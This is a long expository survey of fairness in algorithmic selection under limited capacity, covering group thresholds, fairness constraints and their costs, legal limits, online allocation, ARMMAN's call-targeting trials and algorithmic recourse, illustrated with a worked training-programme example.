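Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that group-specific thresholds are the unique best rule under demographic parity or equal false-positive rates, if risks are spread smoothly enough to avoid ties. The result also holds when the number of people selected is fixed. Wilms and Heitz extend it to partial fairness and to many other measures, including the welfare of the worst-off group. Their proof covers only one fairness measure at a time, so it excludes equalised odds.

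Equalised odds has a harsher effect in the example. Because the base rates are equal, it requires A and B to have equal places and equal successes. B can produce at most 55 successes from 90 places, so A is also limited to 55. The programme could fill A's places with 33 applicants at 0.8 and 57 at 0.5, turning away 117 of A's strongest applicants. Total successes fall to 110, and B gains nothing compared with demographic parity.

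### Upper thresholds

Some constraints can make it best to reject a group's strongest candidates. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, show this for predictive parity when the number of selections is not fixed. In their lending example, predictive parity requires borrowers from each group to repay at the same rate. Their hypothetical bank gains 7 from a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default, so without a constraint it lends to everyone whose probability of repayment is above 0.3. In one simulation, a small group is much more creditworthy than a group ten times its size. Raising the large group's repayment rate would mean refusing many profitable loans, so the bank instead lowers the small group's rate by refusing its most creditworthy members and lending to everyone below a cutoff. They prove that this kind of upper cutoff is optimal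 for a group whenever the common repayment rate is below the group's base rate.

Predictive parity does not determine how a fixed number of places is divided between groups A and B. In the training programme, B's admitted applicants can have an average success rate of at most 0.7, so A's average must come down to 0.7 as well. The 180 places then yield 126 successes whether B gets 50 places or only one, so a programme could satisfy predictive parity while admitting almost no one from B.

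Upper thresholds also appear when a decision helps some people and harms others. Wilms and Heitz simulate a treatment that gives +1 to a patient who has the disease and −1 to one who does not, so it helps on average only when the probability of disease is above 0.5. To bring two groups' average welfare close together, the best rule treats members of the better-off group only if their probability of disease is below a cutoff. This narrows the gap by withholding treatment from the people in that group who would gain most. This cannot happen if selection has the same value for everyone, as under demographic parity.

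### Training a model to meet a constraint

Institutions can set group thresholds after training an ordinary model (post-processing) or build the fairness constraint into training. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) presents the best-known method for building it into training. The method reduces the constrained problem to a series of ordinary learning problems in which some mistakes count more than others. It minimizes classification errors under the constraint, with no limit on the number of people selected.

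For demographic parity, the method starts with two limits for each group: its selection rate may be neither more than ε above the overall rate nor more than ε below it. Each limit has a multiplier, as in the Lagrangian. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. It converts the current multipliers into a surcharge or discount on saying yes to members of each group.
2. It gives each training example the cheaper answer as its label and the difference in cost as its weight, and passes the data to any standard learning algorithm.
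3. It measures how far the resulting classifier misses each limit.
4. It raises the multipliers of violated limits relative to the others, using an exponential formula.

The algorithm stops when neither a better classifier nor different multipliers would change the Lagrangian by more than a chosen amount. The final system draws one of the classifiers at random for each decision.

Suppose the groups are the same size, and the method adds 0.2 to the loss for saying yes in A and subtracts 0.2 in B. Let p be the probability that yes is the correct decision for an applicant. In A, saying yes has an expected loss of (1 − p) + 0.2, while saying no has an expected loss of p, so yes is better when p is above 0.6. In B, yes is better when p is above 0.4. If the learner can tell the groups apart, this method therefore also produces a different threshold for each group.

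Agarwal and colleagues prove that the result has nearly the lowest possible error and nearly satisfies the constraint on new data. The guarantee is weaker for groups with few training examples. On four datasets, including COMPAS, the method generally matched or beat post-processing and two ways of altering the training data. It also requires people's group membership only during training, whereas post-processing requires it for every decision.

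Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, challenged the belief that more complex fairness methods beat simple thresholds. They trained 11,000 models, mostly on American census data, and compared methods for achieving equalised odds. Earlier comparisons had often started from models of different accuracy, or had required post-processing methods, such as group thresholds, to equalise error rates exactly while other methods only had to do so approximately. Once Cruz and Hardt corrected for these differences, group thresholds on the single most accurate model matched or beat every other method they tested. The reductions method also took about ten times as long to train as the unconstrained model. The study covered only tabular data, where standard models probably come close to the best possible predictions. Theory suggests that thresholds do well in that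 case, so the finding may not carry over to images or text.

The reductions method is still in use as part of Fairlearn, an open-source library. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) notes that it works with any learning algorithm that has standard fit and predict functions, and *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends it to decisions with more than two outcomes. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses it as a baseline and finds that it gives better trade-offs than the paper's own model on two criteria when the groups are defined by age. But its random mixture of classifiers ranks people much worse, which is a serious drawback for a programme that fills its places from a ranking.

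Researchers disagree about post-processing. *OT-FairBoost* (2026) calls it generally worse than adapting the model during training. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) combined the two approaches and usually got results between those of each alone. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) mix several thresholds within each group. On COMPAS and census data, they approximately met demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity at once, with little loss of accuracy. This is consistent with the impossibility theorems because their method lets the user choose how much inequality to tolerate. The evidence favours trying thresholds first if an institution has tabular data and may lawfully use group membership.

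### Putting fairness into the utility

A designer can also drop the constraint and maximise a social welfare function, which combines the groups' outcomes into one number. If the function is concave, an extra success counts for more in a group that has fewer. A common family is alpha-fairness. With u for a group's expected successes, the programme maximises the sum over both groups of

u^(1 − α) / (1 − α), or log u when α = 1.

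At α = 0 this is the plain total, so the programme returns to 150/30. At α = 1 it is called proportional fairness. As α grows without limit, the rule approaches max-min fairness, which makes the worse-off group's outcome as high as possible and is often associated with the philosopher John Rawls.

For proportional fairness, the programme maximises the product of the two groups' successes. With x places for A, this is 0.8x × (100 − 0.5x), which peaks at x = 100. The split is 100/80, with 80 successes in A and 50 in B, 130 in total. One more place for A would add 0.8 to A's 80 successes and take 0.5 from B's 50, a 1% change in each, so the product would not rise. Max-min fairness gives a 77/103 split and 123 successes, the same as equal opportunity, because the programme can keep raising B's total until it equals A's.

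At α = 0.7, the best split is 110/70. A fixed penalty for each place of difference could at most make other splits equally good. Under a concave function, the value of helping B falls as B catches up, so an intermediate split can be the single best choice.

Constraints and welfare functions also respond differently to new facts. Suppose B's 350 middling applicants turn out to have a 0.3 chance of benefiting instead of 0.5. Demographic parity still requires a 90/90 split, and total successes fall from 127 to 119. Proportional fairness changes the split to about 123/57, with 136 successes. The welfare function gives B fewer places because places given to its middling applicants now produce fewer successes. People who think B is owed equal places will see this as a defect, but it is the reason to use a welfare function if the goal is to do as much good as possible for both groups.

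Who counts as a party matters even more than α. If the programme applies proportional fairness to 1,000 individuals instead of two groups, the best policy is a lottery that gives everyone an 18% chance of a place and produces 77 successes. Max-min fairness for individuals produces only 34, because it gives about 137 of the 180 places to the 300 people least likely to benefit, who need more places to have the same chance of success as everyone else.

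Gupta and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in the German credit data. Under a max-min standard for borrowers' welfare, the bank could keep about 98% of its maximum utility by using group-specific rules. Removing all inequality in welfare between the groups left it with less than 75%. Gupta and colleagues therefore recommend that the people involved look at the available trade-offs before choosing a fairness standard.

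### The price of fairness

The price of fairness is the share of the best achievable objective that a fairness requirement gives up:

price = (best total − best fair total) / best total.

| Rule | Split of 180 places | Expected successes | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 150/30 | 141 | 0% |
| Equal false-positive rates | 114/66 | 134 | 5% |
| Proportional fairness | 100/80 | 130 | 8% |
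| Demographic parity | 90/90 | 127 | 10% |
| Predictive parity | Anything from 130/50 to 179/1 | 126 | 11% |
| Equal opportunity, or max-min fairness | 77/103 | 123 | 13% |
| Equalised odds | 90/90 | 110 | 22% |

The 10% loss under demographic parity is measured by the objective, which includes only total successes. If the managers were wrong to care only about that total, part of the 10% corrects their mistake and should not be considered a loss.

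Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, worked out how high the price can go. They assume that any mix of two possible outcomes is also possible, and that each of n parties could obtain the same maximum if it had everything to itself. The price is then at most

1 − (2√n − 1) / n for proportional fairness, and

1 − 4n / (n + 1)² for max-min fairness.

For two parties the limits are 8.6% and 11.1%. For ten they are 47% and 67%, and both approach 100% as the number of parties grows. These limits are worst cases, and the actual price depends on the people concerned and on how scarce places are. The training programme's max-min price of 13% exceeds the two-party limit of 11.1% because that limit assumes the groups have equal maxima. With all 180 places, A could achieve 135 successes and B only 100.

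Corbett-Davies and colleagues used data on 3,377 defendants in Broward County to estimate how fairness constraints would affect violent crime, assuming that judges jail 30% of defendants before trial. A single risk cutoff would jail 40% of black and 18% of white defendants. They estimated that, compared with this rule, demographic parity would increase violent crime by released defendants by 9%, and equal false-positive rates would increase it by 7%. Under demographic parity, 17% of those in jail would be people whom the single cutoff would release. The study counts a violent crime only when it leads to an arrest within two years, so if police arrest one group more readily than another, both the risk estimates and the estimated increases in crime are wrong.

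### Score, recommendation or treatment

A constraint can apply to the score, to the recommendation that follows from it, or to the treatment people receive. Suppose the training programme's software recommends 90/90, but staff replace 20 of B's applicants at 0.5 with applicants from A at 0.8. The final split is 110/70, but an audit of the recommendations alone would show perfect parity and miss this gap. Staff could also narrow a gap in the software's recommendations.

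Fairness theorems usually concern scores or automatic decisions, but in court a judge sees the score and then decides. Chouldechova therefore warns that a score can satisfy a fairness criterion and still do disproportionate harm, depending on how people use it. Under a hypothetical policy that gives every high-risk defendant the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum, the gap between two groups' average penalties, among defendants who did not reoffend, equals the difference in the groups' false-positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. If the high-risk label led to extra support instead, the same gap in error rates would mean more help for the group with the higher false-positive rate.

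An institution that wants fair treatment should apply its fairness requirement to the final decision and record any changes staff make to the software's recommendation. This is harder to enforce, because a constraint in the software controls only what it recommends, not what staff decide. Constraining the recommendation is still a useful starting point, provided that nobody reports the fairness of the recommendations as the fairness of the final decisions.

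### Legal limits on group thresholds

American law restricts separate thresholds most explicitly in employment. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lenders may not treat applicants less favourably because of race or sex. In 2023 the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at two universities in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*.

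A single cutoff can also be unlawful. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, an employer can be liable for a neutral test that disproportionately excludes one group, unless the test serves a business need that no less discriminatory alternative would meet. Agarwal and colleagues cite the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. In the training programme, the ratio is 20% for the 150/30 split, 64% for 110/70, and exactly 80% for the 100/80 split from proportional fairness. An employer with a ratio of 20% may have to find a better test, but is not allowed to keep the old one and lower the cutoff for B.

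An executive order of April 2025 made disparate-impact enforcement a low priority for federal agencies, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. Neither step repealed the 1991 Act, which contains both the ban on separate cutoffs and employees' right to sue over disparate impact.

European Union law forbids direct discrimination, treating someone less favourably because of a characteristic such as race or sex. An institution can usually defend indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule disadvantages a group, by showing that the rule is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim, but this defence is generally unavailable for direct discrimination. The law permits some positive action, but in *Abrahamsson* (2000) the Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that automatically preferred less qualified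 candidates of the under-represented sex. If A and B were men and women applying for jobs, a rule that admitted B's applicants at 0.5 ahead of A's at 0.8 would probably fail for the same reason. The EU's AI Act of 2024 lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias, but it does not authorise separate cutoffs.

Moving fairness from a constraint into the utility does not avoid these limits, because the 100/80 split also uses a cutoff of 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B. Removing group membership from the data may not avoid them either. Wilms and Heitz examined a method that trades accuracy against demographic parity on American income data without using the protected attribute. Because other features revealed much of the missing information, the method still learned to apply a lower threshold to one group and a higher one to the other, though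 less sharply than an explicit rule would. They ask whether courts that treat explicit group thresholds as discrimination should treat such a model the same way, but do not answer.

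## Capacity limits

An institution can limit how many people it admits by fixing the number of places or by setting a cutoff score. If the training programme had 200 places instead of 180, a cutoff of 0.7 would admit the same people as a fixed number of places, because exactly 200 applicants score 0.7 or above. If a local factory then closed and 60 more people with a score of 0.8 applied the next year, the cutoff would admit 260 people to 200 places. If 100 of the strongest applicants instead found jobs and did not apply, the cutoff would admit only 100 people and leave 100 places empty, although applicants at 0.5 could have filled them and produced 50 more successes. A new version of the model that scored everyone 0.1 lower would also leave places empty, because applicants who used to score 0.7 would miss the cutoff even though the ranking had not changed.

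A fixed number of places avoids these problems because the cutoff moves with the applicants. But each person's result then depends on who else applies. An applicant who scores 0.7 gets in during the first year but not after the factory closes, when 210 people score higher. A quota also fills every place, even if the last person admitted gains little from it.

An institution that pays for each place and has a limited number of them needs to calculate both the lowest score at which a place is worth its cost, as the bank did for loans, and the score at which places run out. It can then use the higher of the two as its cutoff. This is optimal as long as the value of admitting one person does not depend on who else gets in, but it does depend on that when the objective includes the gap between groups.

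### What one more place is worth

With 180 places, the shadow price of a place is 0.7 successes without a fairness requirement. Under demographic parity it is 0.65, the same as under the cap of 40 on D. This small difference can change a budget. If a place costs 2,000 and the managers value a success at 3,000, one more place is worth 2,100 without parity and 1,950 with it, so they would expand the programme only without parity.

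The shadow price changes with the size of the programme:

| Number of places | Value of the next place, no fairness requirement | Value of the next place, demographic parity | Successes lost to parity at the top of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 5 |
| 100 to 150 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 12.5 |
| 150 to 200 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 15 |
| 200 to 300 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 300 to 600 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

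Under parity, each extra place adds fewer successes than it would without parity up to 200 places, and more between 200 and 300. At 300 places, parity no longer reduces the number of successes, because all of A's strongest applicants have been admitted and the next best applicants in both groups have the same 0.5 chance of success. Managers who disagree over the 14 successes lost to parity at 180 places could eliminate that loss by adding 120 places, if they can afford a programme two-thirds larger. The loss falls exactly to zero only because the example uses round numbers.

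### Groups the institution knows less well

Bachmat and Livni Navon define an information gap using the highest scores. Group A is better known than group B if, above some score, every cutoff would select at least as large a share of A as of B. In the training programme this holds from 0.5 upwards. They prove that if there is such a gap and each group has enough people above that score to fill all the places, max-min fairness gives B a selection rate at least as high as A's. Equal opportunity does the same if the base rates are also equal. The 77/103 split in the training programme is a mild example of this effect.

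In a more extreme case, a fairness requirement can eliminate almost all the successes. Suppose there are 100 places and two groups of 10,000 people, and 100 people in each group would benefit. The institution knows exactly who they are in group A but knows nothing about anyone in group B, so everyone in B scores 0.01. Without a fairness requirement, all 100 places go to A and produce 100 successes. Equal opportunity gives one place to A and 99 to B, which produces about one success in each group. If the groups were ten times as large and only one person in 1,000 would benefit, equal opportunity would reduce the total from 100 to about 0.2. The ratio of the best total to the fair total can therefore be arbitrarily large, meaning that the price of fairness is unbounded.

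For two groups of equal size, Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that proportional fairness always keeps at least half of the best possible total. Let t be the lowest score admitted in a group and S the group's expected successes. At the proportionally fair split, t/S is the same in both groups, because otherwise moving a place from one to the other would raise the product of their successes. Suppose group B has k places under this split, and the unconstrained rule would give group A more places than the split does. Each of B's places yields at least B's t, so B's S is at least k times B's t. Because the ratios are equal, A's S is also at least k times A's t. The unconstrained rule can move at most k places to A, and each adds at most A's t, so the total rises by at most A's S. The best possible total is therefore at most double the fair one.

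Bertsimas and colleagues' limit of 8.6% for two parties was much tighter because they assumed that both could achieve the same maximum. For groups of unequal size, Bachmat and Livni Navon weight each by its size, and the guaranteed share falls from one half to the population share of the group that the unconstrained rule favours. If that group is a tenth of the population, the guarantee is 10%.

They also propose a new criterion, achievable equal opportunity, which requires each group to get the same fraction of its own maximum. A group's maximum is the number of successes the institution could produce by giving that group every place. They reason that people the institution could not have found in any case should not affect the requirement. With m groups, this rule keeps at least 1/m of the best total, and they give an example that comes arbitrarily close to that limit.

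| Rule | Training programme: split | Successes | Unknown group B: split | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 150/30 | 141 | 100/0 | 100 |
| Equal opportunity | 77/103 | 123 | 1/99 | 2 |
| Proportional fairness | 100/80 | 130 | 50/50 | 50.5 |
| Achievable equal opportunity | 92/88 | 127 | 50/50 | 50.5 |

Achievable equal opportunity limits the loss in the total, but it has a drawback that the total does not include. In the extreme case, someone in A who would benefit has a 50% chance of a place, while the same kind of person in B has a 0.5% chance. Under this requirement, the institution owes B less because it knows less about B. It still has some reason to learn who in B would benefit. With that knowledge, its total would stay at 100 without a requirement, but would rise from 50.5 to 100 under achievable equal opportunity and from 2 to 100 under ordinary equal opportunity.

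Their simulations are less extreme. In one, 1% of the population can be given places, and scores vary much more in A than in B. About 23 in every 10,000 people are positive. (The paper says 1,000, but its own probabilities imply 10,000.) The unconstrained rule gives every place to A and finds 1.6 of the 23. Equal opportunity gives nearly three-quarters of the places to B and finds 1.1, about 31% below the unconstrained total. Proportional fairness divides the places about evenly and finds 1.3. In another simulation, with places for 15% of people, max-min fairness loses only about 8%, but the score distributions also differ from those in the first simulation, so extra capacity may explain only part of the improvement.

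### One cutoff for everyone

The rules in that table need a separate cutoff for each group, which American employment law forbids when the groups are races or sexes. Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, look for the best single cutoff under a capacity limit. They score each cutoff by a loss, which the system should make as small as possible:

loss = α × (share of positives missed) + β × (share of negatives selected) + γ × (largest gap between groups in the share of positives selected).

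The weights α, β and γ express how much the institution cares about safety, efficiency and equity. The method finds the cutoff that minimizes loss when capacity is unlimited and the cutoff at which places run out, then uses the higher of the two. Institutions can change the weights or the capacity without retraining the model.

Singh and colleagues tested the method on American income data, COMPAS and data on diabetes patients. In 80.8% of 9,000 configurations, capacity set the cutoff and the weights made no difference. With places for 25% of people, the method selected 70.2% of the positives in the income data, 40.9% in COMPAS and 43.5% in the diabetes data. The COMPAS figure is better than it looks, because if about 45% of defendants reoffend, even a perfect predictor that selected a quarter of all defendants could reach only about 55% of the reoffenders.

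Taking the higher cutoff minimises the loss only if the loss does not fall again above the point where places run out. This condition fails for the training programme with 200 places. With all three weights set to 1, the best cutoff without a limit is 0.5, which would admit 700 people and has a loss of 0.65. Places run out at 0.7, so the method chooses 0.7, with a loss of 1.11. Admitting nobody would miss everyone who would benefit, but it would waste no places and treat both groups alike, so its loss would be only 1.00. The managers would surely prefer a cutoff of 0.7 to closing the programme, which suggests that the loss is a poor measure of what they want.

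The figure of 80.8% applies to the settings that Singh and colleagues tried. In their main experiments, α was between 1 and 3 and β between 0.5 and 1.5, so most combinations favoured selecting many people. When they lowered α to 0.5, capacity set the cutoff in only 32.2% of cases. Averaged over the weights, this share fell from 98.7% when there were places for 10% of people to 42.1% when there were places for 40%. How often capacity sets the cutoff in a real hospital or court depends on that institution's priorities and budget.

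The paper concludes that fairness objectives must be subordinate to capacity. But the weights lose their influence because the method applies a single cutoff to everyone, which leaves nothing to adjust once the number of people who can pass is fixed. With separate cutoffs, the training programme can fill all 180 places and still give 90 to each group. The comparison with demographic parity has the same weakness. The paper's parity rule selected only 0.9% of the diabetes patients when it could have selected 25%, so it found almost none of the positives. A parity rule that filled its places would have done much better.

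The capacity limit is also not strict, although the paper calls it "hard". The method calculates the cutoff from one set of data and applies it to another, where slightly more people may pass than there are places. An institution that cannot exceed its capacity should rank the actual applicants and accept them in order until the places run out.

### Places handed out over time

A decision system cannot rank everyone when people arrive over a year and need an immediate answer. If the training programme knows how its applicants' scores are distributed, it can use the shadow price of 0.7 as its cutoff, accepting everyone at 0.8 and 60% of those at 0.7. Otherwise, it can use a primal-dual method to learn the price as places fill.

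The programme may also have to learn who benefits, which computer scientists call a contextual bandit with knapsacks problem. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2023) describes it this way: the decision-maker sees a person's features, says yes or no, and observes the benefit only for the limited number of people selected. A programme that never admits B's applicants at 0.5 never learns which of them would have succeeded. Admitting some of them uses up places now but can improve later choices.

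When the price placed on capacity changes, an algorithm can treat similar people very differently. *Fair Online Resource Allocation* (En, Faenza and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two almost identical refugees. An algorithm that maximises employment sends one to a city with many jobs and the other to a remote area, to save the remaining city place for a better match who may arrive later. The paper's remedy limits the difference in expected outcomes between any two people who arrive in the same batch, such as one week's intake. The difference may be at most their distance divided by γ, where the distance measures how unlike they are and a larger γ makes the rule stricter. Two identical refugees in the same batch would then enter lotteries with equal expected outcomes.

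En and colleagues prove that as γ grows, the fraction of the unconstrained total that the best fair allocation is guaranteed to achieve shrinks no faster than 1/γ. Their algorithm learns the shadow price of each resource as batches arrive and solves a small fair allocation problem for each batch. Its total shortfall from the best fair result grows at most with the square root of the number of batches, so quadrupling the number of batches halves the guaranteed average shortfall per batch. On survey data from refugees in Kenya, Uganda and Ethiopia, the algorithm came close to the best result possible with full knowledge of future arrivals. The proof assumes that arrivals keep coming from the same distribution, so a sudden crisis could undermine the learned prices just as it would a fixed cutoff. The fairness rule also does not protect two similar people who arrive in different weeks.

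### Phone calls to mothers in India

In some programmes the same people remain eligible every week, and their situation changes whether or not anyone helps them. Researchers call this a restless bandit problem. For example, ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers. Many stop listening, and ARMMAN's health workers have time to phone only a few of them each week.

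*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that chooses which mothers to call. A mother counts as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. Her chance of being engaged the following week depends on whether she is engaged now and whether she gets a call, which gives four probabilities. The objective is the total number of engaged weeks, with later weeks counting for less.

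Finding the exact optimum for thousands of mothers takes too much computation, so the system uses a shortcut that the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed in 1988. For each mother, it calculates the Whittle index, which is the smallest hypothetical subsidy for not calling her that would make calling and not calling equally good. The workers call the mothers with the highest indices, who are not necessarily those most likely to stop listening. Looking only one week ahead, a mother whose chance of listening would rise from 20% to 50% after a call ranks above one whose chance would rise from 5% to 10%.

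Few mothers had received such a call, so the system could not estimate these probabilities for each mother separately. Mate and colleagues sorted 4,238 earlier participants into 40 clusters by how their listening changed without calls. They then assigned new mothers to a cluster using registration details such as age, income and education. They also had to add a minimum number of weeks between calls to the same mother, a constraint the basic model lacks.

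The first trial followed 23,003 mothers in three groups for seven weeks in 2021. One group received the usual service, in which mothers could request a call. In the second group, the system also chose about 225 mothers a week for workers to call. The third group received the same number of extra calls, but workers went through the list in order. The trial measured the total drop in listening below its starting level, summed across weeks. This total drop was 32.0% smaller with the system than with the usual service and 28.3% smaller than with calls in order.

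*Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), a review of the whole project, reports p-values of 0.044 for the comparison with the usual service and 0.098 for that with calls made in order. The second comparison is a better test of the value of choosing whom to call, because both groups received the same number of calls, but its p-value is above the usual 5% threshold. Two follow-up studies in January and May 2022 used different training data and found no significant benefit (*Decision-Focused Evaluation*, 2023).

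A later trial tested a new way of training the system. The original version trained its model to predict the four probabilities accurately, then calculated the index from them. A "decision-focused" version trained the model directly on how much listening its choices would produce. The researchers randomly assigned 9,000 mothers to three equal groups, one for each version and one that received no calls. Workers called 300 mothers a week in each of the first two groups for six weeks. Compared with no calls, the decision-focused version reduced the loss of listening by 31% and the original version reduced it by 10%. Both versions used the same number of calls, so better targeting roughly tripled the effect of each call. The decision-focused version still saved only about 0.3 weeks of listening per call (560 weeks from 1,800 calls).

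ARMMAN began using the system routinely in April 2022, and Verma and colleagues say it has benefited more than 350,000 mothers. Listening is a proxy for health, so a further study of 34,453 women measured behaviour, including whether they took iron and calcium supplements after giving birth. It compared women who received calls with similar women in a control group whom the system would have chosen to call. Verma and colleagues report statistically significant improvements, though the women reported their own behaviour in telephone interviews.

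### Another place or a better prediction

Most of this research takes capacity as given. Perdomo treats it as a choice and asks whether an institution should spend its next sum of money on more places or on better prediction. The prediction-access ratio compares the two:

ratio = gain from slightly more capacity / gain from slightly better prediction.

The institution should expand if this ratio is higher than the cost of the extra capacity divided by the cost of the better prediction. When benefits follow a normal distribution and a linear model predicts them, the ratio is roughly √R² / α, where R² is the share of the variation in benefit that the model explains and α is now the share of people the institution can serve. If the model explains 4% of the variation and the institution can serve 2% of people, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.02 = 10. Expansion is the better buy unless it costs more than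 ten times as much as an equal step in prediction. If the institution can serve 18% of people, as in the training programme, the same model gives a ratio of only 1.1.

Large improvements in prediction can be worth many places. Without a fairness requirement, the entrance test that sorted all 350 of B's applicants at 0.5 would add as many successes as 68 more places. The test that identified only ten certain successes would add about as many as four more places.

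Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, study offices that want to find the people in greatest need. They measure success by the share of the worst-off whom the office screens. They call prediction a "first and last-mile effort" because improving it helps most when the model explains almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes. When R² is between 0.15 and 0.85 and the office can screen no more people than there are in the worst-off group, it finds more of that group by raising capacity by one percentage point than by raising R² by the same amount.

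Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues tested this on records of 274,515 German jobseekers. Their model predicted how long each person would stay unemployed with an R² of 0.15, which is typical for such predictions. About 15% of spells lasted more than a year. To find three-quarters of the people unemployed that long, an office would have to screen about 40% of all jobseekers. Replacing the model with a simple decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper reduced the share found by 1% to 8%, which an office could make up by screening more people. But raising R² by one percentage point may cost much less than interviewing another 1% of jobseekers. When they assumed that improving prediction cost a quarter as much as expanding capacity, it became the better investment in more situations, although expanding capacity was still better when capacity was very small.

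Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, extend the comparison to any two features of a programme, such as the size of a cash payment and the number of households that receive it. They estimate how much welfare the best selection rule would achieve under each design. At the best affordable design, unless one of the features is already at its limit, the ratio of the gains from improving them equals the ratio of their costs, because otherwise moving money from one to the other would do more good. They make this comparison using a programme's own data, with German employment services and cash transfers in Ethiopia as examples, and conclude that no general theory can determine which investment is best everywhere. Earlier studies that they cite reached different conclusions about the value of individual targeting. In Wisconsin schools, an early-warning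 system could deliver much of its value without predicting individual students' risk, while individual targeting of help against eviction clearly outperformed targeting by neighbourhood.

Perdomo's argument for expanding capacity applies only to interventions that help most recipients, such as tutoring or vaccines. An invasive medical test can prevent disease in some patients but harm others through a wrong diagnosis. For such tests, better prediction also protects patients by identifying those who should not be tested, and extra capacity could increase the harm.

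## Recourse for people who are turned down

However the training programme divides its 180 places, it turns away 820 people, many of whom could apply again. Nothing in its objective depends on whether a second application has any hope of success. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, turned that question into a calculation. For a rejected person with features x, such as income and debts, they look for the action a that

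minimises cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = yes and a ∈ A(x).

Here f is the institution's decision rule, which stays fixed, and A(x) is the set of changes the person could make. A(x) might include gaining a degree but not losing one, and it excludes becoming younger. One of the cost measures is based on percentiles, so moving from the 50th to the 70th percentile of income has a value of 0.2. If several features have to change, the measure uses only the largest shift.

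Ustun and colleagues solve the problem for linear rules, which add up weighted features and approve anyone whose total is above a cutoff. In their experiments, standard optimisation software took less than a tenth of a second to find the action that takes the least effort, or to prove that none exists. Repeating the search gives a list of alternatives. In a hypothetical example, someone refused credit could get approved by going from five credit cards to three, reducing a debt of $3,250 to $1,000, or opening both a savings account and a retirement account.

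### Explanation, appeal and recourse

An accurate explanation can still be of no help to an applicant, for example if it says that their age counted against them. American lenders must state the principal reason for refusing credit, but Ustun and colleagues note that these notices may contain nothing a person can act on. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) contrasts two messages to a homeowner who wants a loan for renovations. One says the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been $10,000 higher. The other says the bank could approve the loan if the applicant extended their mortgage from 10 to 20 years. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) cites an argument by Karimi and colleagues that messages like the first tell people where they need to get to but not how to get there.

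In an appeal, the institution reconsiders the same facts, whereas recourse requires the person to change their circumstances to satisfy the existing rule. Someone whose file contains an error needs an appeal. So does a patient passed over for a donor liver, who cannot change their age or diagnosis, but the allocation scheme may not allow one.

In stochastic programming, a branch of optimisation, "recourse" means a correction that the decision-maker makes after learning more. The training programme might fill 170 places in spring and hold back ten until it knows how many people have dropped out. Filling those ten places would be recourse in this sense, although no rejected applicant has done anything.

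### Building recourse into the objective

The strictest option is to require that nobody be permanently shut out. Ustun and colleagues prove that a linear rule meets this requirement if people can change every feature it uses and the rule does not give everyone the same answer. This guarantee can be of little practical use, because a rule that requires someone to raise their income from $50,000 to $1 million technically provides recourse. An institution therefore also needs to limit how difficult the required changes can be. A single unchangeable feature can break the guarantee, even in a rule that predicts as accurately as possible. For example, if a rule requires people to meet all of five yes-or-no conditions, someone who can never meet one of them will always be turned down.

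Ordinary modelling choices can remove recourse by accident. Ustun and colleagues trained several models on credit card records for 30,000 people, using a penalty that simplifies a model by making it drop features. Changing the penalty had little effect on accuracy. Everyone rejected under a small penalty had recourse, but a large penalty left some people without any and raised the median cost of recourse for the rest from 0.20 to 0.39. The obstacle was a feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan, and they suggest recording whether the person has defaulted recently instead. When they left people under 35 out of the training data in a second experiment, the median cost of recourse for young adults was 0.66, compared with 0.14 under a model trained on all ages, although both models approved 10% of people.

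Recourse can also be a penalty during training. Boxer and Neill (2025), in *Realizing the Promises of Algorithmic Recourse through Reliability, Accessibility, and Fairness Principles*, give every person a burden between 0 and 1:

- 0 if the model accepts them
- 1 if it rejects them and they have no feasible action
- (e^(c/λ) − 1) / (e^(c/λ) + 1) if it rejects them and their cheapest action costs c.

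Boxer and Neill set λ to 0.1, so an action with a cost of 0.1 has a burden of 0.46 and one with a cost of 0.3 has a burden of 0.91. Training minimises the error rates, the average burden and two fairness terms together. The fairness terms use a causal model to estimate how much lower each person's burden would have been if they had belonged to the other gender or race. The causal model also traces the side effects of an action. In the paper's simulated mortgage data, for instance, using less of a credit limit also raises the credit score. Accepting an unqualified person reduces their burden to zero, so Boxer and Neill increase the penalty for wrong acceptances to discourage the model from lowering the burden this way.

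They tested the method on simulated mortgage applicants, the German credit data and records of American law students. For the law students, the model predicted who would do better than average in the first year. A model trained only for accuracy left 23% of the people it rejected with no feasible action. The full method left nobody without one and reduced the average cost of recourse from 0.194 to 0.119. But the error rate, the average of the rates for qualified and unqualified people, rose from 0.414 to 0.450, a substantial loss since tossing a coin would score 0.5.

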